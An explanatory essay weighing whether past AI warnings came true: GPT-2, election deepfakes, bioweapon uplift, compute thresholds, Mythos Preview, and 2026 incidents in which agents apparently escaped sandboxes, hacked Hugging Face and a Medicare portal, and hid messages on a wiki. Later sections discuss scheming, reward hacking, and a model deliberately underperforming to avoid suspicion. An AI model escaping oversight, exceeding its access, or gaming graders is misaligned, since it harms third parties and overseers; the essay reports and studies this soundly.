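How a forecaster words a warning seems to affect how much a false alarm lowers trust. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018), students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay a fee or risk losing 100 tokens. In one version the fee was 75 tokens, so paying made sense only when the chance of a loss was above 75 percent. Some students saw the probability for each round, while others saw only advice to pay or to take the risk. When paying was the better choice, students who saw the probability chose correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those who saw only the advice. False alarms made both groups less willing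 to follow later warnings, but had a larger effect on the students who saw only advice. Explaining how the experimenters had worked out the advice did little to help.

Students who lost faith in the forecasts tended to do what they would have done without them, much as Penny's listener should. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings* (2026) reports that false alarms generally don't make people less likely to respond to hazard warnings if they understand the basis for them.

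The studies suggest that false alarms can make people respond less to warnings, but not that people soon stop listening. The studies also involve tornado warnings, about one in four of which is followed by a tornado. Nobody knows how long the public would keep responding to warnings of a catastrophe that had never happened.

### Warnings from people with something to gain

A company may gain from warning about its own product. The warning attracts attention and makes the product sound powerful. It may also lead to rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals can't. Jones, writing for Pull the Plug, suspected AI companies of using fear as advertising.

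How much such a motive matters depends on how likely the company would be to give the same warning if there were no danger. The table shows three invented cases for a listener who starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
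| A company that warns regardless | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A company with some motive to exaggerate | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An independent tester | 80% | 10% | 47% |

In the top row, the company's warning is worthless as evidence, so the listener's belief stays at 10 percent. Someone who sells fire extinguishers will tell every householder that their house might burn down, so the sales pitch should neither raise nor lower a householder's estimate of the risk.

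Alexander's mistake about Biden was partly of this kind. He still thinks Republican operatives would have called Biden demented at every election, whatever his condition. But their unreliability was no reason to feel reassured, and well-meaning people were raising the same concern.

Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about dangers, since a warning can frighten customers and invite stricter regulation. If a company delays a profitable product because of the danger it describes, its warning is less likely to be advertising. People who dismiss a danger can also have something to gain. Barnett and colleagues, who complained that predictions of AI doom can't be tested, published their essay on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They open it by saying that critics think their work will destroy the world. Their interest is a reason not to take their word that AI is safe, but it doesn't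 affect whether their argument is sound, which readers can check for themselves.

Readers can't check a company's private tests in the same way. *The genAI Safety Cry-Wolf Problem*, an opinion essay from 2026, criticizes AI companies for announcing alarming results while controlling the evidence and the timing. It argues that the public will stop being able to tell true warnings from marketing, though it doesn't claim that the companies' warnings are false. It proposes that public institutions, such as the US standards agency NIST and the UK AI Security Institute, screen each new model within days, before its release. If a company made unusually strong claims of danger, the institutions would run deeper tests over the following weeks. These tests could show whether a model helps people hack, but not whether hacking will lead to a catastrophe. A company that expected such tests would also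 have less to gain from raising an alarm it couldn't support.

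## What happened after earlier warnings about AI?

People who accuse AI companies of crying wolf usually cite GPT-2 first. Headlines in February 2019 said OpenAI thought its new text generator was too dangerous to release, although that phrase does not appear in the company's post. OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the full model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology." It said people might use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords).

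OpenAI gave no date or probability. It called the decision an experiment and admitted, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today." A day later, the teaching group fast.ai remarked in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that even OpenAI did not claim to be confident.

As a precaution, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. A version 8 percent of the full size came out in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Outside partners tested the model in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for a version half its size. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. When it released the full model,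 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far."

Those nine quiet months were a poor test, because few people had the full model until August, when two recent Brown University graduates released a copy they had built with about $50,000 worth of computing. The years after November 2019 were a better test, since anyone could download GPT-2, and no major fraud or disinformation campaign is known to have relied on it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, was right to question in MIT Technology Review whether this particular model warranted the fanfare.

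OpenAI had also warned about later models. In its six-month update in August 2019, it wrote that the problems would "grow, rather than diminish, over time," and in November it wrote that misuse would become more likely as the text became more coherent. These warnings have held up well for spam. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI wrote about half of all spam by April 2025.

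*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, looking back on that release. Clark compares AI to financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. Willison adds that by 2024 anybody could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for about $20, so withholding it could only have delayed access to such a model.

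### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected *deepfakes* (realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of real people) to disrupt them. In January, the World Economic Forum published a survey from the previous autumn in which nearly 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, ahead of extreme weather and war. The Forum warned that false information, some of it from AI, might undermine the legitimacy of newly elected governments.

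An example came the same month, when thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. American regulators soon banned AI-generated voices in automated calls and later fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. Technology companies also took precautions. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the candidates in the month before the American election. But these precautions had large gaps, because people could use open models or xAI's Grok, which readily made pictures of politicians.

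Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London then counted the deepfakes and other AI-made falsehoods that had spread widely. They found 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and no sign that any had changed a result. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. In Venezuela, for instance, journalists used AI presenters to hide their identities from the government. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive material cheaply without AI.

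Like Sober's fishing net, such counts catch only some cases. They include material that spread in public but miss a fake recording that circulated in private messages. They can still provide strong evidence against some forecasts. Suppose a forecaster had given each of 60 elections an independent 10 percent chance of being decided by a deepfake, and researchers would have recognised half of such cases. The chance of finding none would then have been under 5 percent. With a 1 percent chance for each election, it would have been 74 percent. Finding none is therefore strong evidence against the forecast that deepfakes would decide many of these elections, but very weak evidence against the forecast that it might happen once.

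It also doesn't show that convincing fakes will stay harmless. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin appeared to show Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 percent of the vote. A fake that persuaded one voter in a hundred could have changed the result only in a much closer election.

The evidence from 2026 is similar. In June, OpenAI reported that a Chinese operation had used ChatGPT to stir up hostility to American data centres, with negligible effect. But PC Gamer observed that politicians who favour data centres were already using such reports to suggest that foreigners were behind the opposition. The operation had given them a way to dismiss real voters, which is closer to the Forum's worry about legitimacy than to a stolen election.

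### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the US Senate an unusually precise warning. He testified that AI could already supply some of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and that there was a substantial risk that within two or three years it would "fill in all the missing pieces," allowing many more people to carry out large attacks. His deadline fell between July 2025 and July 2026.

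The first experiments found little evidence that chatbots helped people prepare biological attacks. RAND, an American policy institute, had teams plan an attack, some with a chatbot and the internet and others with only the internet. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI gave 100 biologists and biology students tasks related to making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but both gains could have been due to chance.

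Both studies came out in January 2024 and tested models from 2023. Amodei's warning was about the models of 2025 and 2026, and he would have expected the earlier ones to have a small effect. The likelihood ratio for his claim was therefore close to 1, although some people took the studies to mean that the fear was unfounded. The results did count against the claim that GPT-4 was already a dangerous tutor.

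The results changed in 2025. In an Anthropic trial, people who wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, while those using only the internet scored 25 percent. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which the company had promised stronger protections, so it activated them in May. They included filters to block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI took similar steps for ChatGPT agent in July, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

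Making a weapon takes much more than a written plan. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory attempting harmless versions of the main steps in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI help completed the core sequence, compared with 7 percent of those with only the internet. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual steps.

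In 2026 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviewed Anthropic's later model Claude Opus 4.6. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, SecureBio called the risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons made with the model's help "very low but not negligible." It rated the risk from new kinds of weapon as low, with substantial uncertainty.

Amodei was thus right that the models would come to know much more within three years, but probably wrong that they would supply *all* the missing pieces by then, since novices still struggled with lab work. The absence of any known large biological attack carried out with AI help is only weak evidence against the danger, because few people want to commit such an attack and the best models refuse to assist. Suppose that, if the danger is real, unprotected models would lead to an attack in 5 percent of years,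 and safeguards stop half of those attacks. A year without an attack would then lower belief in the danger from 50 percent to 49.4 percent.

The safeguards do not cover every model. The Center for AI Safety notes that malicious users can remove the protections from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are now more capable overall than Claude Opus 4 was in 2025. The longer they circulate without an attack, the stronger the evidence will be against the claim that a lack of knowledge was the main thing holding attackers back.

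### The laws that counted operations

Governments needed a way to decide which models to worry about before anyone had tested them, and several chose the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models above 10^26. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans and the ability to shut a model down if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

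Alexander wrote his essay about the doctor partly in reply to opponents of that bill. He reports at Astral Codex Ten that they accused safety advocates of having "freaked out" about models trained with 10^23 operations, then 10^24, and now 10^25. (He gives 10^25 as the bill's threshold, but it was 10^26.) Their argument works only if somebody predicted harm at those earlier levels, and he names nobody who did. The closest well-known warning is an open letter of March 2023 that asked laboratories to pause the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, which outside estimates say took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations to train. Its signatories, too, asked whether people should run the risk and did not predict that the next model would cause a disaster.

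The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and estimated that xAI's Grok 3 had passed 10^26 that February. None caused a catastrophe. That would refute a forecast that models of this size usually cause catastrophes, but a legal threshold only identifies which models to examine, so a harmless model above it doesn't show that the threshold was wrong.

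The thresholds did depend on the auxiliary assumption that the amount of computing used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. That assumption has fared badly. Newsom objected in his veto that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled the best American reasoning models although its training had used only about a third of the European threshold. A regulator who looked only at the number of training operations would have missed it. This does not affect the laws' premise that some models need testing before release, which is what Alexander was defending.

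### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not sell to the public. The model had found thousands of weaknesses in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned that such a model could do serious damage if misused, and gave selected companies access so they could repair their software first.

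Informed Citizen's *The Drill* reports that officials in several countries then met with their countries' banks, and that the White House drafted an executive order for voluntary government inspections of new models before release. By mid-May, security experts were calling the panic excessive, and Reuters had reported that the early alarm was overstated. The order was dropped within hours of being ready to sign.

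Critics compared the episode to GPT-2. In *GPT-2*, a forum thread started by AbuAssar (2026), one commenter thought caution had been fair in 2019, when nobody knew what effects good text generators would have, but called Anthropic's declaration of danger a "marketing gimmick." Another wondered what a company could publish about a real danger without people taking it for marketing.

The comparison leaves out the evidence each company had. OpenAI had imagined how people might misuse GPT-2, while Anthropic had a list of actual flaws that the software's owners could check and repair. A false list would have embarrassed Anthropic within days. Its claim that AI can find large numbers of dangerous weaknesses was therefore well supported on the day of the announcement.

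The claim about the damage was much less certain, and the absence of a major attack by mid-May was weak evidence against it. If an unrestricted release had carried a 30 percent chance of a major attack within a year, the chance of one in the first five weeks would have been about 3 percent, and Anthropic hadn't released the model at all. The sceptics' best evidence was the judgment of security researchers who knew how hard it is to turn a flaw into a working attack. An Informed Citizen accepts their reassurance, but argues that the world got through the spring because one company chose to be careful, and that nothing would make the next one do the same.

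Other powerful models were soon on general sale. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April and, after six hours of expert effort, found a way to switch off its safeguards against hacking, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final version. Anthropic later sold its strongest models in two forms. By November these were Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which was for approved organisations. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, had already criticised an earlier pair for insufficient guardrails, in a statement reproduced in TheZvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

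Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that when Hugging Face came under attack that July, its defenders had to use Chinese models. They could not use the leading American ones because the companies had limited those models' hacking abilities as a condition of release.

No catastrophic attack using these models had occurred by December 2026. This is somewhat better evidence than the lack of attacks in May, because far more people now have access to strong models. But most of them have access through filters, and many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found can no longer be exploited. It is still unknown what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April.

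### The agents that got out

The attack on Hugging Face began while OpenAI was testing its new model GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model on 869 hacking problems, with the models' usual guardrails removed. The models broke out of their sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. The Center for AI Safety reports that they had been out of the sandbox for several days before OpenAI realised, and that they also broke into other companies.

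In the spring, METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, examined the most capable internal systems at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) warned that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment," in which agents run on their own without people knowing. According to METR, as relayed by An Informed Citizen, the agents would have had trouble defending it against people trying to shut it down. The July break-in lasted only days and had a narrow aim, but the agents did operate outside the company without its knowledge.

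More cases came to light once people went looking:

| When it happened | What the agents did | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Claude models left supposedly sealed test environments and broke into three organisations | After the July attack |
| From mid-May | OpenAI agents made over 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, using it as a private message board | September |
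| 18 June | An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal | September |
| 9 to 11 July | OpenAI models escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face | July |

In the Medicare case, the agent used the public reporting page to run its instructions on the government's server without a password, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI discovered the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing old records, and sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The agency that received the email took four days after reading it to notify Australia's cyber-intelligence service (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). The agent may also have affected three other government systems, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI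 hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident unacceptable.

OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). It then began publishing cases under a new disclosure policy, starting with six in September. In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI published four more in October, two of which it rated critical, bringing its published total to 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

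These delays weaken the evidence from apparently harmless milestones. On 1 July 2026, an outsider would have counted the spring's models as harmless, although agents had already broken into several organisations and a government website. Suppose a warning gave each new model a 50 percent chance of causing such a break-in, and outsiders would hear about only one in five before the next model came out. A model with no *reported* break-in would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for a model known to have caused none.

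A rising number of reports can make AI misbehavior seem to be increasing when it isn't. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 13 incidents involving Mythos Preview, 7 involving Claude Opus 4.7 and only 1 involving Opus 4.6, all taken from Anthropic's documents. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often, or Anthropic may have watched it more closely and written more about it. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many tasks each model attempted.

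### What the sceptics say about July

Kate Klonick, a law professor, argued a week after OpenAI's announcement that the real lesson was about hype. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) warns that self-serving stories of AI going rogue could steer regulators towards the wrong remedies. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, made a related point to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026): "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards." The computer scientist Cal Newport also questioned the frightening coverage, citing a news agency's reference to *The Terminator*.

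Klonick and Cools are right that people at OpenAI made the decisions that let this happen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company admitted missing several signs of models breaking out of their test environments. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, told Scientific American he was surprised to learn from a company post that OpenAI had only just begun to monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions. But a warning that companies would lose track of their agents is also about human decisions, and it could come true through careless supervision.

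A separate question is whether the agents merely followed instructions. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the behaviour was "clearly unintended" and that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. One can agree with him without believing that the models resented their sandbox.

Thomas Ptacek, a security expert quoted in Willison (2026), thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with the right tools around it, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, the July incident was weak evidence of a leap in ability. Anyone, including criminals, would also have been able to build such a hacking system for a year, and the lack of a catastrophe in that time is modest evidence against the idea that this ability alone is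 enough to cause one. His explanation fits the other cases less well. Anthropic's test environments leaked too, and OpenAI disclosed that in late July its models and another laboratory's went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI test.

Some readers dismissed the affair as advertising. Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, calls this ridiculous, since OpenAI had lost control of its models, which had hacked a business partner, and the police became involved. A company might still prefer to describe a security failure as proof of its model's brilliance, which is a reason to discount OpenAI's praise of its models. But Hugging Face itself detected the attack, and the Australian government confirmed the intrusion into its portal.

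AI agents have now broken into other people's systems without instructions to do so, as forecast. The damage was small compared with an ordinary large data breach, and fell far short of the $500 million in losses, or the mass casualties, that SB 1047 would have counted as critical harm. It is harder to judge how much we can infer from these incidents about far more capable systems, since that depends on why the models behaved as they did.

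### How the warnings scored

The warning that deepfakes would decide elections in 2024 lost the most support. Little of the harm feared from GPT-2 itself occurred either, but OpenAI had expressed those fears so tentatively that it should lose only a little trust. Its forecast about later models was sound.

The warnings about biological knowledge, automated hacking and uncontrolled agents were partly right. In each case the ability or behaviour appeared roughly as described, but the worst predicted harm did not. Amodei and METR should both gain some credibility from this, but Amodei should gain less because he expected more from the models of 2026 than novices have been able to get out of them.

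Nobody has tested what would happen if the whole public could use the strongest models without safeguards, so the absence of a catastrophic biological or computer attack is little evidence against the most serious of these warnings. The compute thresholds came with no forecast of harm that could be tested.

| Warning | What had happened by December 2026 | What this bears on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could help people deceive others at scale (2019, no probability) | Little known misuse of GPT-2; later models write much of the world's spam | Against harm at this milestone; for harm later and for the mechanism |
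| Deepfakes could disrupt the 2024 elections | Dozens of documented cases, but no result known to have changed | Strongly against confident forecasts for 2024; little about later elections |
| AI could supply all the missing knowledge for biological attacks by 2025–26 ("substantial risk") | Much better plans, little gain in the laboratory, no known large attack | Partly for the mechanism; the catastrophe is untested |
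| Models above 10^25 or 10^26 operations need checking | Dozens built without catastrophe; some smaller models equally capable | Against computing as a measure of danger; no forecast of harm to score |
| Mythos Preview could do serious damage in the wrong hands (2026) | Thousands of real flaws found; no catastrophic attack | For the mechanism; unrestricted release is untested |
| Agents could plausibly operate without their developers' knowledge (2026) | Several break-ins, some hidden for months, with limited damage | For the mechanism and the reliability of those who warned; little directly about catastrophe |

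## Do well-behaved AI models count against a future loss of control?

Millions of people use AI models every day, and the models mostly do what people ask, although some agents broke into other people's systems in 2026. Some researchers regard this record as strong evidence that humans will keep control of more powerful AI, while others think it is hardly evidence. They use *loss of control* to mean that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and nobody can stop or correct them.

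The disagreement is about a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that today's models would behave well if AI development is going to end in loss of control, divided by the probability that they would if it isn't. The ratio is 1 if they would behave equally well in both cases, and well below 1 if models on a path to loss of control would probably have shown signs of trouble by now.

Much of the argument concerns *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training or testing as a strategy to protect goals its developers did not intend. Whichever view is right, a model will behave well if it is too weak to form such a plan or skilled enough to scheme without anyone noticing. Good behaviour is informative only between these stages, when a model could form the plan but would be bad at hiding it.

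Suppose someone gives a 25 percent chance that future models will scheme. They think that if so, today's models would have an 80 percent chance of showing it, provided they have reached this middle stage. No sign appears. How far the forecast should fall depends on how likely it is that the models have got that far:

| Chance that today's models are in the middle stage | Likelihood ratio of seeing no scheming | Forecast of scheming afterwards |
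|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.28 | 9% |

### A forecast that fell from 25 percent to 15

A post from November 2025, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, argues for a fall close to the one in the middle row. It is mainly about DeepSeek's R1, which writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad that people can read. R1 has extensive knowledge of how developers train AI, can reason for many steps, and sometimes *reward hacks*, or cheats to get a good score. In 2022 the author would have seen a real chance that such a model would scheme. But the scratchpads show no scheming in ordinary training, either from R1 or from R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained without any pressure to make its reasoning look harmless.

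The author offers three explanations. The first is that most of what models learn comes from human writing, in which people working hard on a maths problem are seldom plotting against anyone. Later training by trial and error adds little by comparison, since a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn the original model into a reasoning model. The second is that the same network produces both the short answers and the long reasoning, so a pleasant character in one tends to carry over to the other. The third is that the rewards mostly teach the model better ways to do maths. The model can rarely predict how a grader will score it, so scheming would add little to its score.

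The author had put the chance that the first AIs able to speed up alignment research (work on making AI do what its developers intend) tenfold would be scheming at about 25 percent, and these considerations lowered it to about 15. The drop is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 0.53, as if R1's clean scratchpads were about half as likely in a world where those later AIs scheme as in one where they don't. But part of the drop came from the explanations themselves, because the author had not seen them published before R1 existed and took this as a sign that earlier theorising had missed other reasons for comfort too.

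The author barely changed their forecast for vastly superhuman AI, still calls 15 percent high, and supports a ban on developing superintelligence.

One commenter objected that an experimental version of OpenAI's o3 reasons at length about how to earn reward, in language that becomes harder to follow as training goes on. The author replied that those examples came from tests designed to tempt a model into breaking rules and hiding it, but the theory predicts scheming elsewhere too. The commenter, who had worked on the research, said it made no claims about OpenAI's ordinary training. A lack of reports of scheming in ordinary training is weak evidence that it doesn't happen there if nobody has looked closely, and the author agreed that someone should.

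The same commenter thinks R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden long-term goals yet, since developers rarely train models on long tasks. That would put R1 before the middle stage. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gives this some support in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* He says current models don't really pursue coherent goals across settings, so his team tests for covert actions as a simpler substitute.

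### Alignment by default

The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso drew a stronger conclusion and quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he describes today's models as nice and somewhat naive. He finds that with heavier training they have only become better at doing what developers want, whereas the classic account predicted that they would develop strange goals of their own.

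Garriga-Alonso thinks some famous cases of misbehaviour were misunderstandings. In one test by Apollo Research, a model acting as a stock trader bought shares on an illegal tip after a fellow trader told it that everyone was counting on it. He thinks the model inferred that the people it worked for wanted the trade. The rate of such behaviour fell almost to zero when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100 percent when they strongly encouraged it.

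He expects critics to say that the models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He answers that they are also too weak to hide thoughts of a takeover in their written reasoning, and nobody has found a plan to take over the world there. So he thinks they are in the middle stage, where good behaviour is most informative.

Evidence from newer models makes this less certain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to answers it was not supposed to have, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." The model had written this reasoning down, so people could catch it. But in training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware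 of a grader about 5 percent of the time, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Thinking about a grader isn't scheming, but written reasoning that shows no scheming is less reassuring if it leaves out some of the relevant thinking.

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, thinks some people who worry about AI treat only bad news as evidence. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love to others, and many people became more worried about AI. Carlsmith argues that they should also have become less worried when later chatbots didn't behave this way.

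A breakdown and an uneventful model need not shift the odds by the same amount. Suppose each major model has a 20 percent chance of a breakdown like Sydney's if alignment is hard, and a 5 percent chance if it is easy. One breakdown multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by 4, and each model without one multiplies them by 0.84. About eight uneventful models would cancel the effect of Sydney's breakdown, and after twenty, a person should be much less worried than before Sydney appeared.

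### What GPT-4 knew about right and wrong

Matthew Barnett, later one of the three people at Mechanize who criticized Yudkowsky and Soares, argued for revising forecasts in his 2023 post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. The post concerns the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI's writers had often illustrated the danger of AI with stories about wishes. In one, a person wishes for their mother to be far from a burning building, and the wish comes true in a way that kills her. In another, from Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room.

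Barnett separates the problem of specifying human values about as well as an ordinary person could from the problem of making an AI care about them. He argues that MIRI expected both to be hard, and that GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first, since anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought AI would never understand them.

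According to Barnett's summary, MIRI replies that the hard part was always making the AI care about ethics. On this view, GPT-4's grasp of ethics is no evidence about that part, because a dangerous AI would understand ethics too. Anyone who already expected language models to answer ethical questions as easily as other questions also had no reason to change their mind when GPT-4 did so.

Some earlier expectations did fail. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become this good with language so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English." Barnett suspects that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they became dangerous, too late for that understanding to help with alignment. If so, GPT-4's skill with language refuted an important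 auxiliary assumption but left the core claim, that a superintelligent AI would not care about people, mostly untested.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 is also evidence about caring. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he accepts that GPT-4 might be faking its good nature, and that its example doesn't settle how smarter AI will behave. But he finds it more plausible that its good behaviour carries over naturally to new situations, as a person's would.

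### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares think almost none of this evidence bears on the danger they fear. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, they distinguish the time before AI can kill everyone or resist changes to its goals from the time after. People can test their methods only in the first period, but the methods have to work on the first try in the second. An AI that would attack only if it could win would behave well until it could, so its earlier good behaviour would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

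*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, nobody can see where the ladder ends, and the top rung explodes and kills everyone. This is the threshold model with the threshold's existence treated as certain. The essay objects that experience with AI doesn't suggest the world is like this. This objection is weak because the lower rungs would feel the same whether or not the top one explodes.

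Barnett and colleagues make a better objection, that there may be no sharp line between before and after. They point out that nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, yet Microsoft couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI to spend time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people notice problems and fix them. The July 2026 break-in fits this, since the agents escaped for several days before their developers regained control. But people can fix only the problems they notice, and OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare intrusion.

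Even if there is a line, what people learn before it may apply afterwards. A commenter on the same essay gives the example of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia. But many American appliances would burn out in an Australian socket, which supplies about twice the voltage. The outcome depends on whether the two places differ in a way that affects the machine. Becoming able to get away with misbehaving is such a difference for an AI that behaves well because it couldn't get away with it before, but it may not affect an AI that behaves well for other reasons.

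### The easy version

Some of the people who think best of current models agree that the hardest test lies ahead. Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he calls most current models "pretty well aligned" and says that he might trust Claude 3 Opus's values over those of a typical human. Early in 2024 he had estimated the chance of catastrophe from each of three ways that training might go wrong. Nearly two years later, he lowered only one of the figures:

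| What might go wrong | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | View in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text produces a misaligned AI by itself | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a bad character | 10–15% | No new figure; only easily detected cases so far |
| Training on long real-world tasks rewards the pursuit of power | 20–25% | No new figure; hardly tested yet |

The first figure fell because developers had trained far larger models to predict text without producing the AI Hubinger feared. Some models had taken on bad characters, but these were easy to spot because the models wrote down their intentions or did something as blatant as blackmail. Hubinger expects more capable models to hide such traits better.

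The third possibility worries him most. Training a model to run a business for profit over months, for example, rewards it for gaining money and influence and for staying in operation. Developers had done little training of that kind, so models' good behaviour could not show how it would affect them. Good behaviour becomes evidence on this point only as developers train models on longer tasks and the models still behave well.

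Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more hopeful. But in *Alignment is not solved* he writes that developers are still working "on easy mode," because people can read and understand what the models do. Once models take actions that developers can't follow, developers will have to rely on measurements they can't check themselves.

### Passing tests for the wrong reason

A model may also behave well because it has learned to please whoever grades its work. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this *reward-seeking*. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave the same way, so developers can't tell them apart by whether they pass a test.

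To separate them, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. If each copy wrote in the style it believed the grader preferred, the model was siding with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

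They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
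|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

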